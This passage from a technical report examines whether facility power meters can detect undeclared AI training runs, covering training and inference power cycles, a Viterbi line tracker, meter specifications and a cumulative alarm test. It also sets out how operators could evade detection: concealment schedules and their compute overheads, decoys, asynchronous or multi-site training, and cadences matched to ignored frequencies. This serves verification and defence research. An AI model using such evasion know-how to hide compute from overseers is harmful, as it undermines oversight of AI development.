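A simple meter can record a slow cycle more easily than a fast one. A one-second average hides a one-second cycle but preserves about 95% of the swing in a 5.9-second cycle. Meta's existing rack readings might therefore show the Llama cycle if the monitoring system logged them at least every two seconds or so. The disadvantage of a slow cycle is that it repeats less often. Five minutes would contain about 51 steps at 0.17 Hz, compared with 300 at 1 Hz.

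The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it would miss the main Llama cycle. It might still pick up weaker components at whole multiples of that cycle's frequency (0.34 Hz, 0.51 Hz and so on), because a wave with sharp edges contains those frequencies too.

### Faster changes within a step

The chips usually divide each batch into smaller portions, called micro-batches, run the forward and backward passes on each, and add up the gradients before updating the parameters. Wang and colleagues found that each micro-batch had its own rise and fall in power, so a single training step contained several shorter cycles.

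Llama 3.1 405B was too large to fit on one chip. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) describes four ways Meta divided the work between chips. One was pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers of the model to different groups of chips. In the configuration Lockwood lists, the layers were split into 16 stages. Later stages are idle until the first results reach them, and earlier stages run out of work first at the end of the forward pass. Engineers call these idle periods pipeline bubbles.

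If each copy of the model processed 16 micro-batches per step, one would finish about every 0.37 seconds, giving a faster rhythm of 2.7 Hz. Much of this rhythm would cancel out at the facility meter because the stages work on different micro-batches at the same time, so some chips draw less power while others draw more. The pause at the end of the step affects all the chips together and should remain visible.

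*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes still faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase. Power supplies smooth out some of the quickest changes. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a GPU's power draw can change within microseconds, but the power supply's input current takes longer to respond, so changes at the facility level take about 50 milliseconds.

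Fast oscillations can also come from electrical equipment rather than AI work. The same review describes oscillations at 49 and 71 Hz in a Meta facility, caused by interactions between power supplies and the building's electrical network. In another case, a data center's owner traced a 10 to 11 Hz oscillation to its backup power units. A regular signal in a power trace is therefore not enough to show that a site is training a model.

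### How inference differs

Inference also has high-power and low-power phases. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that GPUs draw 80–90% of their rated power during prefill, when they read the prompt, and 40–60% during decode, when they generate the answer. For an H100, that is 560–630 W during prefill and 280–420 W during decode.

Users send prompts at different times and receive answers of different lengths. Modern systems therefore use continuous batching, which adds new requests to the batch being processed as others finish. A chip may be reading one user's prompt while generating answers for several others. Wilkins and colleagues found that the chip's power draw rises and falls with the number of active requests until the chip is close to fully loaded.

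Vercellino and colleagues measured this limit with a 70-billion-parameter model on a server with four H100s. Average power leveled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 prompts per second, compared with a rated maximum of 3.5 kW for the chips and processors. Sending more prompts mainly made users wait longer. Power sometimes dropped suddenly even when the request rate was steady.

The main difference from training is that little causes separate inference servers to change power at the same moment. Their fluctuations partly cancel, so the total power draw of a site with many servers should be smoother than that of any one server. But the published measurements come from individual servers or small groups, and no recording from a large inference site is available to show how fully the fluctuations cancel.

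Inference can also make power draw periodic. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running on a server, replacing each one as soon as it finished. Requests that started together tended to finish together, so the server alternated between short bursts of prefill and longer periods of decode. If each answer took ten seconds, power would rise and fall at about 0.1 Hz, which is within the range of real training runs. Irregular requests from users would normally disrupt this pattern, but a company generating thousands of answers of similar length could sustain it.

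To measure how regular a trace is, Wang and colleagues use spectral entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

Here pₖ is the share of the variation in power at frequency k, out of K frequencies. H is 0 if all the variation is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly across all K. A synchronized training run and the batch of similar answers should both have a low H, so H alone can't distinguish them.

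Inference can also produce large power swings. The timing of requests affected the shape of the inference traces more than any other factor tested. When requests arrived rarely or in bursts, the chips fell back to idle between them. The usual range of power readings widened from about 20 W to 1,100 W, and the fastest changes became about twenty times as steep.

These datasets are limited evidence of what facility meters would record. Wang and colleagues used at most four GPUs in each main fine-tuning run and relied on the chips' own sensors, which on A100s and H100s measure power only part of the time. Their inference readings also came from a smoothed counter that reduces short peaks. Vercellino and colleagues also used on-chip sensors, with an error of about 5%.

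Inference power rises and falls over the day with the number of user requests. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference center using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Demand rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. The pattern was clearest when the servers were moderately busy. At 80% average utilization, it was much flatter because many servers were already at their limit.

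A second simulation covered a 10 MW center that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs, with submission times taken from researchers' jobs at a Shanghai laboratory. Power draw also followed a daily pattern, with more jobs starting after 8 a.m. and peaks after 4 p.m. A single training run lasting weeks would not normally follow office hours, but many small runs can, so a verifier can't conclude from a daily rise and fall in power that a site is serving users.

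## Can a facility meter pick out a training run?

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether software could find the training cycle in a facility meter's readings. They used simulated power traces because companies have not released their facility-scale recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software caught at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator did not try to hide them. The software missed some runs when the operator did try to hide them, but hiding them took much more computation.

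### The simulated data center

The detector has to decide whether the operator is running the declared inference or has replaced it with a large training run. In both cases the main job gets 90% of the peak power, and eight small background jobs (four training runs and four fine-tuning runs) share the rest. Each small job has its own weak power cycle, so the detector can't report training whenever it finds a cycle.

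The researchers simulated training with the model by Ko and Zhu, in which the cadence lies between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. In that model, the length of each step varies at random, but the average cadence stays the same throughout a run. Real runs can slow for minutes or hours when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, so they added a slow drift that moves the cadence away from its starting value and lets it return over roughly 50 steps.

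They measured drift as the standard deviation of the cadence and tested values from 0 to 1.5 Hz. A 30% slowdown in a run at 1 Hz changes its cadence by 0.3 Hz, so the lower part of that range covers serious faults.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it. The modeled power averages a little over half of the peak. Most of the variation is noise from decode, which is spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz with no preferred frequency, and its strength rises and falls over several seconds. Prefill adds short bursts at random times, about one every 12 seconds.

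The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, with a random error of about 0.5%. Each test used 200 training traces and 200 inference traces, each 300 seconds long.

### Following a line that moves

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A training run with a steady cadence produces a narrow peak, called a line. The detector looks for a line whose frequency may drift slowly. Sonar operators developed this method, called Viterbi tracking, to follow the sound of distant vessels, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

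The tracker works in four steps:

1. It divides the 300-second trace into 16-second frames. Each frame starts 8 seconds after the previous one, so neighboring frames overlap by half and there are 36 in total.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, the band the tracker searches.
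3. It compares the power in each bin with the median bin of the same frame and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. The result, L, is the bin's contrast. A typical bin has a contrast near 0, and a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the median power.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

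Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty for each bin the path moves between one frame and the next. The researchers set λ to 1. The penalty discourages the path from jumping to the brightest bin in every frame, which would let pure noise score well. The path can still follow a line that moves by about 0.008 Hz per second, as long as the line is bright enough to outweigh the penalty.

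The computer doesn't have to try all 23³⁶ (about 10⁴⁹) possible paths. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths to the next frame. The whole search takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The next table shows invented contrasts for four frames and four of the bins.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
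| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8125 Hz | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The best path stays at 0.8750 Hz for two frames and then moves up to 0.9375 Hz. Its contrasts add up to 3.0 + 2.5 + 3.2 + 2.8 = 11.5. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for the single move leaves 10.5, and dividing by four frames gives a score of about 2.6.

A path that stayed at 0.8750 Hz throughout would score only 1.5. A path through the brightest bin in every frame would collect 12.1, but it would incur a penalty of 3 for moving up two bins and back down one, and would score about 2.3. The tracker therefore ignores the bright bin at 1.0000 Hz in the second frame, which is probably noise.

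The tracker reports training when V is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of simulated inference traces exceeded it, which put it at about 0.91. The tracker finds a best path even in noise, and in one published example an inference trace scored 0.73.

### Detection when the cadence drifts

A simpler test is to look for one tall peak in the spectrum of the whole trace. Kimpson and colleagues used a version called a matched filter, which averages the spectra of 51-second segments and compares the highest peak with the median. Segments this long separate frequencies only 0.02 Hz apart, so a steady cadence produces a sharp peak. If the cadence varies over a range of 0.4 Hz, the same power spreads across about 20 frequency bins, and the peak may no longer stand out.

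| Drift in cadence | Runs the tracker caught | Runs the matched filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker still caught 99% of runs at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test caught no more than 3% at any drift, because it needs the cycle to stay in phase for the full five minutes and ordinary variation in step length was enough to prevent that.

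For comparison, the researchers built a benchmark detector that used the average spectra of simulated training and simulated inference, which no verifier would have for a real site. It detected every run at every level of drift, so the traces contained enough information to identify even the 4% of runs that the tracker missed.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 200 inference traces, two of which exceeded the threshold. By a standard statistical estimate, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. A verifier would want thousands of inference traces before relying on the threshold to accuse anyone.

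### What the meter has to record

Kimpson and colleagues then tested a slower meter. They varied the sampling rate and the averaging window, separately and together, and both had to stay within their limits at the same time.

| Meter setting | Runs the tracker caught |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Close to 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
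| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

Two readings a second are enough because the tracker only has to find a spectral line, regardless of its true frequency. Aliasing makes cadences above 1 Hz appear at lower frequencies. A 1.3 Hz cadence, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz, which is still inside the search band.

Many meters filter out fast changes to prevent this distortion. This filtering would also remove the faster cadences, so the verifier would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

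The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also reduce detection. When the simulated equipment removed half of the power swing near the cadence, detection hardly changed. When it removed at least 90% of the swing near the upper middle of the band, the tracker caught only 45% to 63% of runs.

Grid operators already own instruments that are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings on the transmission grid, usually report 30 or 60 times a second. According to NASPI, a North American group that promotes their use, operators have widely deployed them to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, a range that includes the tracker's entire band. A verifier could use a utility's existing records if it trusted the utility. But in a rival state, the utility might answer to the same government as the data center's operator, so the verifier would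 probably want its own meter.

Such instruments have already recorded cycles from a real data center. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) studied a site rated at 100 MW in the territory of Dominion Energy, a utility based in Virginia. The site's power swung by 10 to 15 MW. Engineers noticed the swings after a nearby power line went out of service, which sent the fluctuating power through a single line and set off alarms there. The swings at first looked like grid instability, but a longer record showed that the data center had been cycling before the outage as well.

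Over about a year, the cycle was most often at 0.2 Hz, with long stretches at 0.4 or 0.7 Hz. In December 2024 its frequency drifted continuously, much as the tracker's designers assumed a training cadence would. So an instrument on the grid can record a slow, drifting cycle from a large data center. But Mishra and colleagues did not identify what computing work produced the cycle, so we can't tell from their record how often the tracker would be right.

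### From five-minute windows to whole days

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 2.9 false alarms a day at an honest facility. If the windows were independent, only about one day in 18 would pass without a false alarm. A verifier watching 50 honest facilities would get an average of 144 false alarms a day.

One alarm is therefore weak evidence, but a real training run usually triggers the tracker in almost every window. Kimpson and colleagues designed a second test that accumulates the evidence across windows. It starts by ranking each window's score against 5,000 simulated windows of inference:

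p = (1 + number of inference windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means that inference rarely produces such a high score. The test converts p into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

It then multiplies the values of e from successive windows and raises an alarm when the running product passes 1,000.

| Score of the window | p | e |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than all 5,000 inference windows | 0.0002 | 35 |
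| At the edge of the top 1% | 0.01 | 5 |
| At the edge of the top quarter | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lower than all 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two windows of the first kind, each contributing a factor of about 35, multiply to about 1,250, so an obvious training run would trigger the alarm in ten minutes. Windows at the edge of the top 1% contribute a factor of only 5 each, so the alarm would take five windows, or 25 minutes, because four multiply to only 625 and five to 3,125.

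At an honest facility, e averages 1, like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. For the same reason, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The verifier can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. This is consistent with the limit, given how few alarms there were. The guarantee assumes that the windows are independent when there is no training. At a real site, an unusual background load could last for weeks and raise the scores of many windows together.

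The test also becomes slower to raise an alarm after a long honest period. Three-quarters of honest windows have an e below 1, so although the average stays at 1, the running product at a typical honest facility shrinks steadily. After one day, the product would be around 10⁻²⁴. If an undeclared run started then, the test would take about 90 minutes to raise an alarm, even if every window gave the strongest possible evidence. After a month, it would take most of two days.

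The verifier could avoid this by restarting the test every day, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 0.1% per facility per day, 50 honest facilities would produce about one false alarm every 20 days, which is far easier to investigate than 144 a day.

### Operators who try to hide

The researchers also assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification but can't tamper with the meter. They tested eight concealment strategies at 46 settings in total. At 43 settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. At the other three, it caught 88%, 76% and 45%. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing a large share of windows, up to 88%, under seven of the eight strategies.

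Concealment is useful only if the operator can tolerate slower training. Kimpson and colleagues ran four of the eight concealment strategies on a single A100 to measure the slowdown. The two settings that reduced detection to 88% and 76% increased the time needed to process the same data by 375% and 159%, respectively, so a 100-day run would take 475 or 259 days. The researchers did not measure the slowdown from the other four strategies, but the tracker caught every window in which the simulated operator used them.

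The setting that reduced detection to 45% made the model learn less from the same data, without slowing the chips. In a small training experiment, the operator needed 267% more computation to match the quality of an honest run. A variation reduced detection further, to 27% of windows, and needed only 93% more computation than an honest run, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the honest and hidden runs.

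The cumulative test recovered most of these runs. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs with each of the two strategies that affected learning.

| Time observed | Caught, strategy needing 267% more computation | Caught, strategy needing 93% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The other 13% of runs with the cheaper strategy went undetected all day. Monitoring for longer would probably catch few of them. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the running product would tend to stay below the alarm level indefinitely.

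Whether a run escaped depended on its characteristics as well as on luck, so an operator who knows the detector could estimate a run's chances in advance. The 13% is therefore not the odds an operator faces. The extra compute needed to hide a run is a better guide to how much protection the meter provides. A hidden run equivalent to an honest one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.93 × 10²⁶ FLOP and almost twice the electricity. Scher and Thiergart had suspected that a state could disguise training as inference with a slowdown of about 20%. The strategies that worked against this detector had several times that overhead, though a state with plenty of chips might still accept it.

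A better detector could narrow the gap a little. The tracker scores only the best path, but a related method adds up the evidence from all possible paths. That method raised the share of windows caught from 28% to 36% for the cheaper strategy and from 45% to 61% for the other, but it still missed most of the windows the tracker had missed. The study also left out energy storage between the chips and the meter, which could flatten the cycle without slowing the training.

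### The cost of hiding at larger scale

The 93% and 267% figures come from a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens. One such run takes 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than a billion times larger.

The experiment used only one dataset and repeated each schedule three times, and theory doesn't extend the result very reliably. For the strategy with the higher overhead, a standard formula gave an overhead of between 53% and 184%, depending on the value assumed for one property of the training problem. With the value measured in the experiment, the formula predicted 163%, well short of the measured overhead of 267%. The overhead for a frontier model could be quite different from either number.

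This uncertainty matters because the only drawback of the strategy that worked best was the loss of learning. If a large model lost much less, an operator could hide at least some runs with little drawback. The researchers also tried only a limited set of strategies, and a better one may exist.

### The inference model

Detection rates mean little without a reliable false-alarm rate, which depends on what honest inference looks like. The model of inference is the least supported part of the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving systems schedule work, but they have not checked it against recordings, as Ko and Zhu did for training.

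They designed their simulated inference to have no regular cycle, but real inference can have one. Wang and colleagues found such a cycle when a server handled similar requests in sync. The cycle would fall inside the tracker's band if each batch of answers took between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, which is plausible for short answers. This could set off the tracker at a site that runs only inference.

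The researchers also made the simulated inference fluctuate strongly, intending to make the test harder, but this may have made it easier for this detector. The tracker compares each bin with the other bins in the same frame, so stronger noise doesn't raise the score unless it contains a line. Strong noise can, however, mask the weak cycles of the small background jobs.

In the simulation, decode noise is typically 40% of the inference job's peak power, as it might be on a single server. Across 1,000 independent servers, most of the noise would cancel, leaving about 1.3%. Each permitted fine-tuning job in the background swings by about 1% of the site's peak, and its swing is concentrated around one frequency, so it would probably stand out clearly against this quieter inference. Honest sites would then score higher, so the verifier would have to raise the threshold and might miss some of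 the larger runs.

Removing the background jobs from the simulation changed detection rates by at most two percentage points, but the researchers tested this with the noisy version of inference. Repeating the test with quieter inference would show how much the threshold depends on this choice.

A verifier could avoid the inference model by setting the threshold from the site's own readings, taken while inspectors were sure that no large training run was under way. This would work only if the site's normal behavior stayed the same, but the Dominion site switched between several patterns during the year, each lasting days or longer. A threshold set during one pattern might give far too many false alarms, or too few detections, during the next.

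### The search band

The power draw of some large runs rises and falls at a frequency inside the tracker's band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* shows a recorded profile that swings between 50% and 100% of the rated load once a second, which is a larger drop than the 30% in the simulation.

Other evidence points to slower cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. The step-time calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gave 0.17 Hz, and the most common cycle at the Dominion site was 0.2 Hz.

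A cycle too slow for the band may still produce a signal inside it, at multiples of the cycle's frequency. If computing fills two-thirds of each step, the component at twice the step frequency has half the amplitude of the main one and a quarter of its power. A run at 0.2 Hz would then have a weaker line at 0.4 Hz, which the tracker could find. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs with step frequencies below the band, so the detection rate for them is unknown.

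They suggest extending the search to lower frequencies, which requires longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz but less than one at 0.05 Hz, where it would have to last 96 seconds to contain about five. A trace with 36 such frames would take half an hour instead of five minutes. The wait would hardly matter for a training run that lasts weeks, but a cadence that drifted within a frame would start to blur, as it does in the matched filter. Extending the search to higher frequencies is simpler and mainly requires a faster meter.

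The tracker also assumes synchronous training. If groups of chips worked without waiting for one another, there might be no common cycle to find, and the study does not claim that the tracker could detect such training. Detecting a run also does not show how large it is. If an agreement allows training below a threshold, the verifier would still need the energy total to judge whether the run exceeded it.

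Studies in this field often rely on simulation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reviewed 160 documents and found that almost all simulation studies of these power swings use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from telemetry. A small laboratory can't easily measure the swings itself. On a single A100, the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, because one chip has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware.

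## What happens when several kinds of work share the facility?

In the detection tests, one job used 90% of the simulated site's peak power. Real sites may divide their chips among inference, fine-tuning, experiments and scientific work, with one meter measuring them all. A synchronized training run can still stand out, but it is harder to tell how much energy the run used, or whether the rhythm in the measurements came from a forbidden run, a permitted one or something other than training.

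### How loads add

Average power adds up directly: 5 MW of training and 20 MW of inference make 25 MW. Fluctuations add up fully only when they happen at the same time. If N chips each vary by s watts, the variation in their total is

S = s × √[N + N(N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the power of any two chips. When all the chips move together, ρ is 1 and S is s × N. When they move independently, ρ is 0 and S is s × √N.

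Suppose a site has 80,000 chips, each with swings of 300 W. A training run uses 8,000 of them and the rest run inference.

| Load | How the chips vary | Combined swing |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 8,000 chips | All together | 2.4 MW |
| Inference, 72,000 chips | Independently | 80 kW |
| Inference, 72,000 chips | In groups of 72 | 680 kW |

In the last row, each group acts as a single load with swings of 21.6 kW, and 1,000 such groups combine to 21.6 × √1,000, or about 680 kW. Some grouping is likely because operators often split a large model across several chips, and Wang and colleagues found that the power draw of chips sharing a model changes together. The average correlation between chips in this row is only about 0.001, but it makes the fluctuations more than eight times as large.

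The training run uses a tenth of the chips, yet its power swing is 3.5 times that of the grouped inference. Its power also varies at close to one frequency, while inference noise covers a wide range. If the 680 kW of inference noise were spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, each of the tracker's frequency bins would contain only about 86 kW. By this rough calculation, even a job on 300 chips could produce a visible line in the spectrum. A verifier with one meter for the whole site might therefore detect many small jobs along with the large one.

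Wilkins and colleagues studied how inference loads combine, using a model fitted to measured servers. In a simulated hall of 240 servers, the typical variation fell from 58% of average power for one server to 13% for the whole hall. If the servers' loads had been fully independent, it would have fallen to about 4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which affects all the servers. They warn that AI agents could weaken this smoothing effect, since one completed answer can trigger a burst of further requests.

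Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an operator could hide a run by giving it a smaller share of the site. Their tracker caught every run, even when the main run had only 20% of the peak power. But the other 80% went to eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and none went to inference. Those jobs had their own rhythms, which may have helped trigger the tracker, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a small run among a large amount of inference. In a separate test where unrelated work made up half of the load, three other detection methods each caught the training run every time.

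Sharing causes more trouble for the energy estimate. The chips at Meta's 150 MW site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about 14 days, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only a tenth of the energy they use in that time. If inference used the rest, an 11% error in its predicted energy could conceal the run. Predicting inference energy that accurately is difficult because the energy per operation in decode can vary a hundredfold with the number of users each chip serves at once.

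### Work that resembles training

Several ordinary kinds of work can mislead a verifier who assumes that all the energy went to typical 16-bit training.

| Work | Effect on the estimated amount | Effect on the judgment of type |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted fine-tuning | Too high or too low, depending on the method | Has the same basic cycle as other training |
| Many small training runs | Total may be right, but doesn't reveal the largest run | Several weak rhythms instead of one strong one |
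| Batch inference | Usually too high | Can be periodic if answers have similar lengths |
| Dedicated prefill servers | Fairly accurate | High power, possibly with a regular cycle |
| Scientific simulation | Too high if it uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | Can have a training-like cycle |
| Power controllers | Little effect | Can add a rhythm that no job produces |

Fine-tuning repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and update as other training, but may need less arithmetic. A popular method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Wang and colleagues count about four FLOP per parameter per token for this method, instead of six. QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen parameters in four bits, needs about the same arithmetic as LoRA, but in their measurements it ran more slowly and used more energy than either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

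Small runs can add up to far more computation than the large run they support. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU time used to develop Olmo 3, an open family of language models. The final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while experiments, failed runs and other development work took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. They also cite an estimate that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies. If a site performed 10²⁶ FLOP for a project like Olmo 3, the final runs might make up about 1.8 × 10²⁵ of that.

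The size of the power swings could help distinguish one large run from many small ones. In the example above, a run on 8,000 chips changes the power draw by 2.4 MW at one cadence. Sixteen separate runs on 500 chips would each change it by 150 kW, at different cadences. But each chip's power can drop by anywhere from about 30% to 80%, so the size of a swing gives the number of chips only to within a factor of nearly three.

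Batch inference can use as many chips as a training run. The Olmo 3 project spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer generating synthetic training data, although those chips were less powerful than the H100s that trained the models. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that such batch work could have a training-like cycle. They raise the same concern about servers that handle only prefill, which repeat synchronized forward passes and data transfers under sustained demand. But if each server works through its own queue, the cycles should partly cancel across the site.

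Scientific simulations can also alternate between heavy and light work. *Minos* (2026) compares the power draw of an AMD chip running a language model with that of the same chip running LSMS, a materials-physics simulation, and finds distinct phases in both. According to Ansari, power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling.

A chip's own power management can make its power draw oscillate. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, inside the band their tracker searches. It appeared when the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. Since separate chips' controllers should act independently, the combined oscillation of N chips would grow only with √N. If each chip's power moved by 30 W, 80,000 chips would together contribute about 8.5 kW, far less than a 2.4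 MW training swing. Oscillations caused by a single controller for a whole hall would not average out this way.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

- a decoy that performs every training calculation and then discards the update
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the model
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle
- a power controller that switches about once every 2.5 seconds
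- inference whose requests rise and fall 0.9 times a second

All three classification methods tested separated ordinary simulated training from ordinary simulated inference perfectly, but each labeled all five non-training loads as training at least 97% of the time.

A better classifier could probably recognize some of these loads, but not the decoy. The decoy's power trace is the same as that of real training, so a detector that uses only the trace can't distinguish the two, even with a faster meter. An operator who wants to hide training has no reason to run a decoy, so the more practical worry is that an honest operator's site will be wrongly flagged. A dishonest operator could also claim that a training run's power pattern comes from a declared simulation.

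One partial remedy comes from gravitational-wave research, where scientists keep lists of frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard signals that match them. A verifier could make such a list for each site, though this would require access to the equipment. An operator who knew the list could change a training run's cadence to match one of the ignored frequencies.

### Reinforcement learning

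In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of language-model training, the model generates responses to a batch of prompts and another program scores the responses. The training system then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. Much of the work is therefore inference, even though its purpose is training.

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes three ways to divide this work among chips. The last column of the table below gives the pattern a shared meter would probably record for each.

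| Arrangement | How it works | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips in turn | All the chips generate responses, then all train | A slow alternation across the whole cluster |
| Separate groups in step | One group generates while the other waits, then they swap | One group's power rises as the other's falls, partly canceling |
| Separate groups, asynchronous | Both groups work at once, and training uses slightly older responses | A weak common cycle, or none |

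The full cycle is much slower than an ordinary training step. In *TAILROLL* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model took 976 seconds per cycle when responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and 3,135 seconds when that limit was doubled. For a leading 32-billion-parameter model, *SortedRL* (2026) reports 15 to 20 minutes for the generation stage alone.

A 976-second cycle has a frequency of about 0.001 Hz, roughly 1/300 of the lowest frequency the tracker searches for. Fitting five of these cycles into each of the tracker's 36 overlapping frames would require about 25 hours of readings. The 3,135-second cycle would require more than three days. A run lasting weeks would leave enough time, but cycle length depends on response length, which can change as the model learns.

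Measurements of how much of the cycle goes to generation vary widely:

- 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for long reasoning, in a small test reported by *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026)
- 62% in the slower *TAILROLL* test
- 60–80% according to *BatchGen* (2026)
- 84% for a code model and 91% for a math model, according to *History Rhymes* (2025)

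Power is unlikely to stay constant during generation. Most responses finish early, but the system often waits for the longest ones before training. In an example from *BatchGen*, 16 chips begin with 256 responses, but for 30–80% of the generation time eight or fewer are still running and most of the chips are idle. A meter that took one reading a minute might record a high level, a long decline and then a jump when training began. It is not yet known whether a verifier could reliably recognize this pattern.

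The Olmo 3 measurements show that the chips that do the training can draw only a small share of the power. The project ran generation and training asynchronously on separate groups of chips. Generation chips drew about 600 W each, while training chips averaged only 130 to 220 W because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy in the final stages of training.

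Generation probably accounted for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the energy. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the system trained once on every token it generated, generation would account for a quarter of the operations, and each generation operation would have used about twenty times as much energy as a training operation. The ratio would be lower if some responses were discarded before training. A verifier who assumed the efficiency of ordinary training would greatly overestimate the computation, as with a lightly used chatbot. The parties to an agreement would also have to decide whether the computation used to generate responses counts toward a training threshold.

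An operator can reduce the energy use of reinforcement learning without slowing it much. In one test with 8 H100s generating responses and 32 training, lower clock speeds cut the chips' energy per training token by 28% and reduced throughput by 0.4%. If the verifier assumed normal clock speeds when predicting the job's energy use, the operator could use the saved energy for undeclared work.

*ROSE* (2026) describes a system that makes classification even harder because it generates responses for reinforcement learning on chips that also serve users. A chip might switch between the two tasks from one moment to the next. Both could be the same kind of inference, and power readings would not show whether a response went to a user or was used for training.

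### Asynchronous and multi-site training

Ordinary training can also be asynchronous, with groups of chips working at their own pace. If the chips within each group still wait for one another, each group's power draw rises and falls on its own schedule. Dividing 8,000 chips into eight independent groups would reduce the combined swing from 2.4 MW to about 850 kW. With 111 groups of about 72 chips, the swing would be about 230 kW, less than the 680 kW from the grouped inference in the earlier example. This would make the run harder to see, but the operator would have to make training work well with so little coordination.

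Kimpson and colleagues simulated what they call an asynchronous run. Their three classification methods detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. The run still had a cadence, though it drifted and slipped from step to step, so even the 100% result doesn't show that the method would work on training with no common cycle.

An operator could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and suggest that verifiers may need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided equally among 20 sites would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each, so the operator could claim that each site was doing a separate, permitted run below 10²⁵ FLOP.

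When a training run is spread across several sites, the power meter at each site should still record a cycle as long as the chips there finish their steps together. If the sites exchanged results after every step, their cycles would have the same frequency, and a verifier could look for the match. With only occasional exchanges, each site might cycle at its own rate, and only the pauses for communication would coincide. Nobody appears to have published power recordings from such a run.

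### Classifying jobs on scientific computers

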